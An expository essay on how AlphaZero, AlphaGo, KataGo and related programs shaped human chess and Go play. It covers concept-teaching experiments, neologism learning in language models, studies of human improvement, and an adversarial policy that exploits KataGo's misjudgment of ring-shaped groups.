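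Schut and colleagues say that in both positions White improves a piece with a quiet move and prepares an unconventional long-term sacrifice. They describe the concept more fully as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals. Either description would fit many master games. They also found links between the concept and White's space and recapturing, which fit the moves, since the b4 advance gains space and the queen sacrifice ends with a recapture. Rook activity and king safety also matter, but all four ideas are involved in most middlegames, so naming them hardly narrows the concept down. The researchers admit that it isn't immediately clear what the two examples have in common.

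### Moving the attack to the other side

In the third position, White's queen and both rooks are aimed at the kingside, where Black's king stands on f8 with little protection. The grandmaster played Rxh5, a capture that continues the attack. Schut and colleagues expect most players to choose the same move.

AlphaZero plays 37.Qc1, returning the queen to White's first row as part of a plan to bring the other pieces to the queenside too. The plan takes pressure off Black's king and needs many moves, giving Black time to reorganise, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as dynamic manoeuvres of the pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

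The plan is based on an old idea that a grandmaster would know, the principle of two weaknesses. Chess manuals advise a player whose attack has stalled to open a second front far from the first, because the defenders can't cover both. The timing of 37.Qc1 is unusual because players normally switch sides after an attack has stalled, and here the attack still looks promising. To find the move, a player has to conclude that the attack leads nowhere before trying it, and that Black can't make good use of the free moves.

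### A concept that a player did not learn

Another concept gave less encouraging results. A grandmaster found one of its moves, the kingside pawn advance 33.g4, before any teaching, but missed another, the queenside pawn advance 18.a4, after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

The player's success with 33.g4 counts against the claim that the concept lies outside human knowledge, at least for this position. The scoring rule required an acceptable reason as well as the right move, so the player presumably understood much of the idea. The failure with 18.a4 is harder to interpret. The player may have missed what the two positions share, or the positions may share only a direction in AlphaZero's network and nothing a person could use. The 18.a4 puzzle may also just be harder.

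### A draw that a grandmaster would not want

In the next position, AlphaZero, playing Black, forces a draw with 58...g4. A grandmaster called this the wrong move in practice, because it gives a human opponent no chance to make a mistake.

As a made-up example, suppose Black can either take a certain draw or play another move that continues the game in a level position. If Black plays on, the opponent later blunders and loses in 20 per cent of games, Black does so in 10 per cent, and the rest are drawn. Black's expected score is then 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.55, better than the 0.5 from the draw. Against an opponent who never blunders, playing on would score 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45, so Black should take the draw.

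The grandmaster's objection and AlphaZero's move can therefore both be right. AlphaZero learned its values from games against itself, so its training did not teach it where people tend to go wrong. The grandmaster is using that knowledge. The experiment's scoring doesn't account for this, so a player who understands the drawing line but prefers to play on gets no credit, just like one who never notices it.

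### New ideas or new priorities

In every position where the plan is known in detail, its parts are familiar. Schut and colleagues write that the elements of the concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 are known from other contexts, and that the novelty is in combining them in these positions. In *Game Changer*, his 2019 book with Natasha Regan, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler had similarly found that much of AlphaZero's play matches what players have worked out over the past 200 years.

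The grandmasters' comments show that they respected the moves and didn't expect them. They called the ideas "clever", "very interesting" and "very nice", and one wrote that a move was "something new". Another found the positions very complicated and hard to plan in, and a comment written after seeing a solution called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". These comments are sometimes taken as evidence that the ideas themselves were new. But a player can call a move new when only its use in that position is new, and "hard to spot" describes an idea that a player recognises once someone points it out.

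Much of chess knowledge consists of combinations of old ideas that proved useful often enough to be worth remembering. In the minority attack, for instance, a player advances two pawns against three to leave the opponent with a weak pawn. Every part of the plan is elementary, but it counts as a concept because it recurs and players can recognise when it applies. Almost every middlegame contains some combination that no one has played before, so novelty alone does not make a combination a concept. If AlphaZero's combinations recur as the minority attack does, they are new concepts in the sense that matters to players. The evidence that they do is that one concept vector fits several positions, which can happen by chance, and that the grandmasters' scores rose somewhat.

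Go has examples of novelty that are easier to check. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games. It rediscovered the standard sequences that people play in the corners and later dropped some in favour of its own, according to an interview with its lead researcher, David Silver, quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero plays differently from humans for two reasons. One is a difference in prior beliefs about which ideas matter and where they apply. For example, AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. The other is that AlphaZero learned to play the best move, while people try to beat a particular opponent.

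The disagreement over 58...g4 comes almost entirely from different aims, and prior beliefs are the best explanation for the one over 37.Qc1. The other two plans are harder to assign to one cause because each depends on both a long calculation and an unusual judgment of the result. A player might not have calculated as far as the queen sacrifice after 9.Bg5, or might have seen it and dismissed it as losing.

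Researchers could separate these two possibilities by showing players the position after White's fourteenth move, with the queen already gone, and asking who stands better. Four grandmasters could each have answered in a few minutes. Those who choose White had the right judgment but missed the line, while those who choose Black weigh the position differently from AlphaZero and would have rejected 9.Bg5 even if they had calculated faster.

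Studying AlphaZero's positions would help people more if most disagreements came from judgment than if most came from calculation. Players could learn something general and lasting from differences in judgment, such as how much an exposed king matters, but they can't acquire AlphaZero's speed.

### Do other engines agree?

All of these judgments come from AlphaZero's analysis or the researchers' reading of it. Chess engines have improved a great deal since AlphaZero appeared, and the puzzles from the human experiment are public, so anyone with a good computer could check them with a current engine. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a check of the whole set.

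*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* analyses only 9.Bg5. It compares the position after the queen sacrifice with the same position with the pawn still on h7, and finds that White has the advantage in the first and Black is much better in the second. This agrees with what Schut and colleagues say about the pawn. The post doesn't name an engine or give numerical evaluations. Its analysis is also not enough to show that 9.Bg5 is the best move, because the move must beat all the alternatives against Black's best replies, including those that avoid the sacrifice.

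A full check would involve running an engine on each puzzle for a fixed time and comparing its ratings of AlphaZero's move and the grandmaster's. A large gap in AlphaZero's favour would confirm that the grandmaster missed something. If the engine rated the moves about equally, the grandmaster made no real mistake, and the puzzle would only measure agreement on a matter of taste. The claim about 37.Qc1 is especially easy to test, since Schut and colleagues say that no other plan keeps the advantage.

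Agreement between engines would show that a move is good, but not that the concept vector captures the reason, because another engine could choose the same move for different reasons.

### Why the concepts have no names

Schut and colleagues wrote their descriptions of the concepts afterwards, by looking at the examples, and they say the descriptions may miss much of the concepts' depth. They also suggest that a truly new concept might need a new term, because describing any idea in existing words makes it sound familiar.

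Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) develop this into a general argument in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, and that new words for machine concepts would let people refer to them and gradually learn what they mean. Been Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study. Chess players did something similar with words such as "fork" and "pin", which came out of many games and discussions and make conversations between players much shorter.

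According to Hewitt and colleagues, a useful word has to be specific enough to tell people something and general enough to apply often. The complete calculation inside AlphaZero's network is exact, but no one could learn chess from it. The statement that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is true and easy to remember, but it won't help anyone decide whether to give up a pawn on move 26. The description of the concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 is also too general to help a player choose a move.

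New words could also keep us from assuming that a machine's concepts match our own. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the "sentiment neuron", the name researchers gave to a single number in a language model that tracked how positive or negative a text was. A new word would have reminded people that the model's version might differ from what they mean by sentiment. The same caution applies to the "king safety" that McGrath and colleagues' probes found in AlphaZero's network.

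Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words are enough, because a long description can convey any idea. They accept that such a description may be possible but reply that it would be too clumsy to use in conversation or to combine with other words. If people had to describe a house each time they mentioned one, they would probably not have come up with the word "houseboat". The chess positions partly support the objection, since a few paragraphs of ordinary language can explain why 9.Bg5 works. But such paragraphs can't yet explain what makes 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 examples of one concept. A new word wouldn't explain it either, because people would first need to see what the two moves have in common.

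The grandmasters had to guess which puzzles belonged together, so a name for each concept might have helped them even without a definition. If each puzzle had carried an arbitrary label for its concept, such as a made-up syllable, the players could have compared the four examples of each concept and looked for what they shared. The labels would have suggested nothing about the content, so they would have avoided the misleading descriptions that worried the researchers. Players could then have sorted new positions under these labels. If they sorted them as AlphaZero's concept vectors do, the labels would have acquired a meaning that people share.

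Hewitt and colleagues cite the AlphaZero study as proof that alien concepts are learnable, and say the researchers successfully taught them to the grandmasters. The results of four players are too little evidence for such a strong claim.

### Teaching new words to language models

Researchers have since tried the idea of new words on language models. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. They train only the new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. Each training example is a question that ends by asking for the kind of answer the new word stands for, paired with a response that has the desired property, such as being a single sentence. After 2,100 examples, the word should make the model answer in that way.

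They tested seven simple properties, including short answers, flattery and deliberately wrong answers, on 100 new questions each. On a scale where 0 per cent is the model's normal behaviour and 100 per cent is the behaviour in the training examples, the new words reached 92 per cent on average. The word for long answers scored lowest, at 36 per cent.

The model could also describe some of the new words in English, although it had seen no definitions. It described the word for wrong answers as meaning a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. To check such descriptions, the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with its description and measured whether the model behaved the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation. Long descriptions reached 83 per cent on average, but the best single-word synonym the model offered reached only 39 per cent.

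The model's output included an odd synonym, "lack", for the word that stood for single-sentence answers. Asking the model for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they work on models but make no sense to people.

This matters for any attempt to use a model to name AlphaZero's concepts. A description could pass the plug-in test, which only measures whether the words work on a machine, and still teach a grandmaster nothing. A better test for chess would be to give the description to strong players and measure whether they find more of AlphaZero's moves on unseen puzzles than players without it.

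The language-model experiments were also easier because people had chosen the seven properties beforehand, so the researchers knew what a correct description would say. No one knows the correct description of a machine-only concept. The closest case in the paper is a word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigns higher probability, a standard that people can't easily put into words. The researchers trained this word together with words for short answers and for answers containing numbers, and could then ask for some of the three properties without the others.

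AlphaZero has no vocabulary, but researchers could use a concept's puzzles to train a new word in a language model that understands chess positions, then ask the model what the word means. No one appears to have tried this with AlphaZero's concepts. Such a model would probably have learned chess from human writing, so it might answer with a familiar phrase that only roughly fits the concept.

Later work, such as *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), has concentrated on using the new words to control how a model behaves. That paper also cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, who found that language models perform poorly on words that people have recently coined. Replacing one word in a sentence with a newer near-synonym reduced the quality of machine translation by almost half on average.

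### Explanations in English

Other researchers have tried to get programs to explain chess moves in ordinary English. Schut and colleagues mention a 2018 system that learned from posts on a social forum to comment on each move of a game, the commercial service DecodeChess, and ChessGPT, a 2023 project that combines learning to play with learning language. A system trained on what people write about chess will tend to describe a move as people would. This could work well for 9.Bg5, because the reason for it can be put in familiar terms, but the training comments contain no correct explanation of the concept that connects it with 21.Qd2.

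A fluent comment can also be wrong about why the program chose the move. A commentator could correctly say that 21.Qd2 protects the pawn on f4 but leave out the b4 advance, and a reader could not notice the omission. The rules that Press and Golubev had language models write are easier to check, because anyone can run them on new positions and count the errors.

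## What Go and chess players have learned from superhuman programs

The four grandmasters studied positions that researchers had chosen with the help of AlphaZero's network. Most players who learn from superhuman programs don't examine the programs' internals. They replay the programs' games, and since 2017 Go players have also been able to run strong programs at home to check their own moves. Tens of thousands of recorded games show how professional play changed over these years. But nobody controlled who studied what, so it is hard to tell what the players learned and how much of it came from programs.

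In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19×19 grid, and the stones never move. A player captures a connected group by occupying the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins. Black moves first, so White gets extra points. Players count the lines of the board from the nearest edge.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, in Seoul on 10 March 2016. Its move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. David Silver said in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

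A shoulder hit on the fourth line presses down a stone on the third, so the opponent gets a narrow strip of territory along the side while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre. A shoulder hit on the fifth line gives the opponent a wider strip, and experts thought this was too much territory to give up for a wall.

Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, Lucas Baker was explaining the game to colleagues. Marc Lanctot recalls that Baker paused, tried to work out the move's purpose, and said he wouldn't expect to see it in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would go.

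AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The 2016 program could estimate this because it had learned from human games as well as from playing itself. Its search worked much like AlphaZero's. If the search started move 37 at that probability and another move at 0.5, and their average values were equal, it would have visited the other move about 5,000 times before trying move 37 once. AlphaGo must therefore have chosen move 37 because its search found good values in the lines that followed.

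Silver calls the move brilliant and says it was part of a pattern in the middle of the board that won the game. He also says players now consider such a move reasonable. Silver led the project, so a check by a separate program is useful. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analyses the game with KataGo, an open-source program stronger than any human. AlphaGo, playing Black, started with a win probability of about 40 per cent because White's 7.5 points of compensation slightly outweigh the advantage of moving first. The largest single jump in AlphaGo's favour came at move 50, and from then on it was clearly winning.

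Move 37 could still have been brilliant even though the jump in the estimate came 13 moves later. A strong program's estimate is already based on good play from both sides, so a brilliant move that the program has already predicted barely changes it. Large jumps mostly come from the opponent's mistakes. If moves are counted from AlphaGo's first stone, move 50 was Lee's, and a mistake by Lee probably did more to decide the game than any single move by AlphaGo.

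In 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Master, beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. Ke said afterwards that computers had shown thousands of years of human tactics to be "completely wrong" (quoted in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). Records of human openings suggest that he overstated this.

### How the openings changed

AlphaGo Zero replaced some of Go's standard corner sequences, called joseki, with its own. Professionals then began to study the new versions, and Silver says these are now the norm in top competitions.

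The best-known change in Go is the early invasion at the 3-3 point, where the third lines from the two edges of a corner cross. If the opponent has a stone on the 4-4 point, the invader can take the corner at once, but the opponent gets a wall facing the centre. Teachers used to advise waiting until other stones had made the wall less valuable. Strong programs often invade within the first few moves, and many professionals now do the same.

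Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, measured how much openings changed overall, using 118,348 high-level games between humans played from 1600 to 2024. Of these, 31,559 games by 1,852 players were played in 2016 or later.

His main measure looks at the first two moves, one by each side. After allowing for the symmetry of the board, players have used only 256 such pairs, and the eight commonest account for 90 per cent of games. He measured variety with the effective number of openings,

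D = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of games that begin with opening i. If players used ten openings equally often, D would be 10. Over the whole database it is 11.1.

Variety reached its lowest point in 2012 and rose moderately after AlphaGo. In 2018 the mix of openings changed sharply from the year before, but the yearly change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. The yearly change in moves 3 to 5 followed the same pattern. Beheim also mapped openings to a depth of 50 moves, and the map shows several new clusters of games from 1868 to 1945 but none after 2016.

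He concludes that programs changed opening play gradually, and points out that programs trained without human games chose many of the openings people already preferred. This is good evidence against Ke's verdict, at least for the first few stones.

However, the first two moves are a coarse measure, because early 3-3 invasions and new joseki come after them. The 50-move map could show such changes, but it reduces each opening to two coordinates and so keeps only the largest differences between games. A professional who had to relearn a dozen corner sequences after 2016 might reasonably feel that the opening had been transformed.

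Other researchers appear to disagree about whether play has become more varied. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found a clear rise in new moves after AlphaGo, as Beheim reports. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that players had converged on fewer patterns, according to Cerioli and colleagues.

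Players can adopt new moves while the variety of their play falls. Suppose they choose equally among ten continuations. If a program suggests an eleventh that players then choose in half their games, and the old ten share the rest equally, the effective number of continuations drops from 10 to about 6.3. This is roughly what one would expect when thousands of players consult the same few programs.

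### Whether professionals make better decisions

A new move can be worse than the one it replaces, so researchers also score the quality of moves. In Go, they usually compare the win probability after the player's move with that after a strong program's choice. *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the release of a free program to study the effect of training. According to a summary of this work in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), the quality of Go players' moves stayed about level until a free deep-learning program came out in early 2017. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and settled two points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

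AlphaGo's games against Lee had been public since March 2016. If players had only needed to see the games, the quality of their play should have started to rise that spring. The later improvement may have come from having their own programs, which let them try the move they would have played and see the reply. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study could not do this. The delay doesn't prove that the programs helped, since professionals may have needed a year to absorb the games.

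An earlier study by Shin, Kim and colleagues (2021), *Human learning from artificial intelligence*, comes closer to an experiment. Some South Korean players were doing military service when the free programs appeared and had no access to them. According to Bilalić and colleagues, these players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Soldiers probably have less time for ordinary practice, which could explain part of the gap. But comparing these two groups gives much stronger evidence than comparing different years, because both groups experienced the same changes in the game.

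The 2023 study also found that new moves were associated with higher quality after the programs arrived. Shin and colleagues take this as a sign that programs encouraged players to leave old habits and explore. They count a move as new if it does not appear in earlier game records, so a player may have found it with a program at home and memorised it before the game.

These scores are also somewhat circular, because they come from the same kind of program that the players train with. If such programs share a mistaken preference and players adopt it, the players' scores rise although their play has not improved. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites related evidence from a program similar to AlphaGo Zero that replayed human games from the last 300 years. The share of human moves that matched the program's choices had been growing for a long time, and it rose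 steeply from 2017. The earlier growth is reassuring, because players could not yet have copied the program's choices.

### Keeping more of the board unsettled

Cerioli and colleagues measured a different change, in what they call strategic tension, or how many unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. For each position, they build a network whose nodes are groups of stones and contested areas. They place a stone on a random empty point and use KataGo to predict who will control each part of the board before and after. They repeat this with several random stones. The link between two nodes is stronger if their predicted control tends to shift together, and weaker the farther apart they are. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths.

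Suppose a position has four groups and every link between groups has strength 1. If the groups form two separate pairs, the largest eigenvalue is 1, and a player can deal with one pair at a time. If all four groups link with one another, the largest eigenvalue is 3, and a move in any group affects the other three.

The study applied the measure to about 150 professional games from each four-year period between 1980 and 2026. Total tension over the first 200 moves stayed about level until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. A straight line fitted to the whole series has an r² of 0.64. Professionals since 2016 have played with more tension than those of 2000–2015, but around the middle of the game they play with slightly less than Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero.

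General improvement can't easily explain the rise in tension. Across ranks, tension falls as skill increases, because beginners' stones are constantly in contact and in danger of capture. But tension in professional games has risen as professionals have become stronger.

Cerioli and colleagues attribute the change to learning from AI, but it began about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee. They suggest that players were already responding to early programs such as Crazy Stone, which used tree search without deep neural networks. This is hard to believe, because leading professionals had little reason to imitate a program so much weaker than they were. Bilalić and colleagues put Crazy Stone at about 2000 Elo and the best human at almost 4000, and a gap of 2,000 points gives the weaker player an expected score of about 1 point in 100,000 games.

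Online play, stronger international competition or a different mix of tournaments in the sample could have started the rise. The peak just after 2016 fits an effect of AlphaGo better. A straight line fitted to 47 years of data can't separate these causes, and the study has no comparison group of professionals without access to programs.

One detail suggests that players did more than imitate the look of engine play. In computer tournaments, programs tend to play farther from the previous move and less often in contact with enemy stones than professionals do. Since 2016, professionals have moved slightly the other way on both counts, even as the tension in their games rose. (Leela Zero is close to human players on these measures, so not all programs share the habit.)

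Professionals also find the complicated positions hard. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost at least three points, and considered only games that were still undecided. Professionals made errors on 4.4 per cent of moves and the tournament programs on 2.1 per cent. The professionals' error rate was close to zero in the first 40 moves and approached 15 per cent late in the game. The study used KataGo to identify errors, and KataGo can misjudge certain positions badly, but that is unlikely to explain such a steady rise.

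### Chess after AlphaZero

Chess programs overtook the best human players in the mid-2000s, more than a decade before AlphaZero, so players already had superhuman opponents to study. DeepMind released ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. In January 2019, Sadler and Regan's *Game Changer* added many others with detailed analysis. By then players could also run Leela Chess Zero themselves.

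One theme of the book is the advance of the rook's pawn, the pawn on the a-file or h-file. AlphaZero often pushes its h-pawn to h5 or h6 while the queens are still on the board, to take squares away from the enemy king. Although beginners learn to develop their pieces before moving pawns at the edge, strong players knew this attack long before AlphaZero. They could learn from its games that the attack works in quieter positions than they had thought, and that a pawn on h6 can be useful even if no attack follows at once.

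Magnus Carlsen, world champion from 2013 to 2023, is the most famous player to have learned from AlphaZero. In June 2019 he called it his "hero" and said his style of play had become very different. He gave up material for activity more readily than before, and from July 2018 to October 2020 he went 125 games without a loss, winning 42 of them.

Bilalić and colleagues looked for such effects in over 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021. Their sample included each year's 20 highest-rated players, the top 20 under the age of 20, the top 20 over 65, and the opponents of all these players. They compared moves 11 to 60 of each game with the choices of Stockfish 16, a recent engine rated about 700 points above Carlsen. Their main score, accuracy, depends on how well a player's moves preserve the player's winning chances.

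The best players improved gradually over the four decades, and the leading juniors improved sharply around 1999, when strong programs and large game databases became easy to get. Bilalić and colleagues write in their introduction that the best players also improved markedly in the late 2010s, but their results show no such improvement. Accuracy fell in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because games had become faster and many players competed from home during the pandemic.

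Across the whole period, the top players' accuracy and the rating of the best available engine have a correlation of 0.75. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two quantities that rise over 37 years will correlate.

The difference from Go makes sense because the new chess engines were, by the researchers' estimate, less than 30 Elo points stronger than the old ones, which already beat every human. Go players, by contrast, went within about a year from programs they could beat easily to programs they could not beat.

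Carlsen's own accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was among his best but lower than in 2012–2013. He may still have learned from the programs, because a change in style can win games against people without improving accuracy as engines measure it. If Stockfish rates a sacrifice and a quiet move as equally good, both give the same accuracy, but the sacrifice may be much harder to answer.

Chess players also learned from computers that were not yet superhuman. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) compared West German players in the 1980s, who could buy chess computers, with Soviet players, who mostly could not. The West Germans improved more, according to Bilalić and colleagues, but only those who were weaker than the computers benefited. The two countries also differed in many other ways, including how they trained their players. Still, the finding that only the weaker players benefited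 fits the idea that players learn from a program mainly when it is better than they are, which is another reason to doubt that Crazy Stone influenced professional Go players.

### A machine's strategy in a chain of learners

Game records can't show how people would have played without the programs. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* avoids this problem because the researchers randomly chose which groups of people would learn from a machine. They recruited 1,155 people online and based part of their pay on their results.

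The task was a puzzle with 12 nodes joined by links. A player made ten moves along the links, which were worth between −50 and 400 points each, and could see only the links leading away from nodes already visited. Always taking the most valuable link earned at most 2,000 points, from ten links worth 200 each. A better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 to reach the links worth 400, which earned up to 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650 points.

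The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other 15, a small neural network that had learned the task by trial and error filled three of the eight places in the first generation.

From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from, without knowing which of the five were machines. For each of four puzzles, the learner watched a solution, copied it, and then tried the puzzle alone. The learner then solved four new puzzles, and the next generation could watch those solutions.

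In the human populations, one of 600 people found the better strategy, and it spread to four others. In the mixed populations, 90 per cent of the second generation chose a machine as their teacher. The strategy lasted through every generation in 9 of the 15 mixed populations and died out in the other 6. The mixed populations outscored the human ones by about 405 points per puzzle in the second generation and by 229 in the fifth, so their advantage shrank by over 40 per cent in three steps from person to person.

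The experiment shows that people can keep a strategy they would almost never find themselves, after the machines have gone. It doesn't show that learning the strategy from a machine rather than a person makes a difference. The researchers could have tested that with populations in which a few people secretly knew the strategy from the start.

The task also fell within a narrow range of difficulty. In pilot studies, people found simpler strategies without help and could not pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. Some of AlphaZero's chess plans are closer to the strategies people could not pass on. Learners could also see the scores, so they knew whom to imitate. In a computer simulation of the experiment, the machines' lasting advantage disappeared when learners chose their teachers at random. A chess player who tries a new plan in five tournament games has far less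 reliable evidence of how good it is.

### Copying a move and understanding it

Two players may make the same moves for years, though one copies them and the other understands the reasons for them. The first repeats a move in positions like those where they saw it, while the second can also find it in positions that look different, and will reject it where the reason no longer holds.

Go players copied the judgments of stronger players long before programs existed. Beheim describes a popular eighth move in one opening, with a respectable winning record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, called it poor, and it soon disappeared from professional play. Some players may have worked out why he was right, but others probably stopped playing it because he had said so, and the game records look the same either way.

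The studies differ in how well they can tell the two apart:

| Study | What it measures | Could copying explain the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Beheim | The mix of openings | Yes |
| Shin and colleagues (2023) | New moves and their quality | Partly, because players memorise analysis done at home |
| Cerioli and colleagues | Tension over 200 moves | Hardly by copying single moves, but perhaps by imitating a style |
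| Bilalić and colleagues | Accuracy from move 11 to 60 | Partly, because prepared moves often continue past move 10 |
| *Experimental Evidence* | Scores on new puzzles and written strategies | Not by copying moves, but by following a rule blindly |

The laboratory experiment comes closest, because every puzzle was new to the player and nobody could score well by repeating remembered moves. The participants also described their approach in writing, and three people who didn't know which condition a text came from checked whether it mentioned accepting losses. About 30 to 50 per cent of the human players in the mixed populations mentioned it in each generation after the first, while almost nobody in the human populations did.

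But a participant could write "take the losses first" without knowing that the losses lead to the 400-point links. The researchers had also thrown out the roughly 9 per cent of generated puzzles in which always taking the best immediate link beat always taking the losses. The rule was a good guide to the remaining puzzles, so players could do well by following it without understanding why it worked. If the researchers had kept the discarded puzzles and let players see enough of the links to recognise them, players who understood the strategy would have stopped following the rule on those puzzles.

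The poker program Libratus, which beat leading professionals in 2017, sometimes bet many times the amount already in the pot. Good players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players, who make them for no reason. Noam Brown, who led the project, told an interviewer that the professionals took up the idea after the match. In his account, which Dharna and colleagues quote, the bets work only in the right situations and with the right balance of strong hands and bluffs. A player who copied only the size of the bets would be playing like the bad players.

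The early 3-3 invasion would make a good test of whether Go professionals understand a move they learned from programs or only copy it. Researchers could show them pairs of positions that differ by a few stones elsewhere on the board, so that the invasion is right in one and wrong in the other. A player who had only copied the programs would tend to invade in both. If researchers taught professionals concepts taken from a Go program's network, as Schut and colleagues did in chess, they could use similar pairs to test whether the professionals understood those concepts.

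## Where superhuman programs go wrong

KataGo, the program that Cerioli and colleagues used to judge professional games, loses most games against an opponent that a novice can beat. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained this opponent in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by having it play KataGo until it found a mistake that KataGo makes reliably. KataGo had been available since 2019 and many professionals had studied with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the mistake before.

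### An opponent trained against one program

The opponent, which the paper calls an adversary, learned much as AlphaZero does, with a policy-value network and Monte Carlo tree search. But it played a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and trained only on its own moves, since it had no reason to imitate KataGo's. Its search used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies, so it planned for the moves KataGo would probably play, even when better ones existed. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

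A new adversary network would lose nearly every game to the finished KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak checkpoints. They moved to a stronger checkpoint each time the adversary won more than half its games, and later gradually increased KataGo's search.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary got KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected that KataGo would have won under the usual human rules, because people remove hopeless stones before counting the score. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo trained under the computer rules and was set to play by them. Their reply is fair, but the trick reveals little about KataGo's understanding of Go.

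The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a second one. It also beat KataGo without the restriction:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

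Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo overtakes the best humans at about 128 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary used only 600 simulations per move, and training it took 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary itself plays Go poorly. It ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games on a public server. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and almost any club player beats the adversary. Elo gives each player a single number, so no ratings can describe all these results.

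According to Wang and colleagues, Timbers and colleagues used a similar attack to win 65 per cent of Go games against a replica of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations per move. Estimates of the replica's strength at that setting range from a good professional to slightly better than any human.

### The ring of stones

The empty points next to a group of stones are its liberties. A group that encloses two separate points, called eyes, can never be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

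The second adversary first places a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed ring. The adversary then slowly encircles the ring from outside and captures it.

In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary started its small group on move 20 and began the encirclement on move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most of the adversary's wins, KataGo's estimate stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

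To test whether the ring itself causes the error, Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differ by a stone or two. The ring is closed in one position and broken in the other, while the liberties and the best moves stay the same and the score changes by a point at most. Many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently. A few groups of numbers in layer 26 of the network also change sharply. McGrath and colleagues found that chess rarely allows such a clean comparison.

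David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the network misjudges ring-shaped groups because of how it passes information from stone to stone. In a ring, the network can't detect when the information has returned to its starting point, so it may count the same liberties several times and rate the group as safe.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose the stones in a chain share no liberties, and the network keeps two running totals at each stone, one for the liberties in each direction along the chain. At each step, the network adds the next stone's liberties to each total. If the chain has two ends, the totals stop growing when they reach the ends, and the two totals plus the stone's own liberties give the correct count for the chain.

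Joining the ends makes a ring of twelve stones with two liberties. After twelve steps, each total has gone once round the ring and includes both liberties, so the count is at least 4. After 24 steps, it is at least 8. The group looks secure by this count, but the opponent needs only two moves to capture it.

Wu's explanation is still a hypothesis. Wu added liberty counts to KataGo's input after Go programs had misjudged other large groups, so a simple miscount can't be the whole error. The double counting may affect a broader judgment, such as whether the group has enough eyes or room to escape.

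### Ordinary positions and all positions

The counting method in the example is correct for every group that doesn't form a ring, and rings are rare in normal play. It is therefore a reliable guide to whether a group is safe in positions that arise when strong players, or copies of one program, play each other. A method that was reliable in all positions would count a ring only once.

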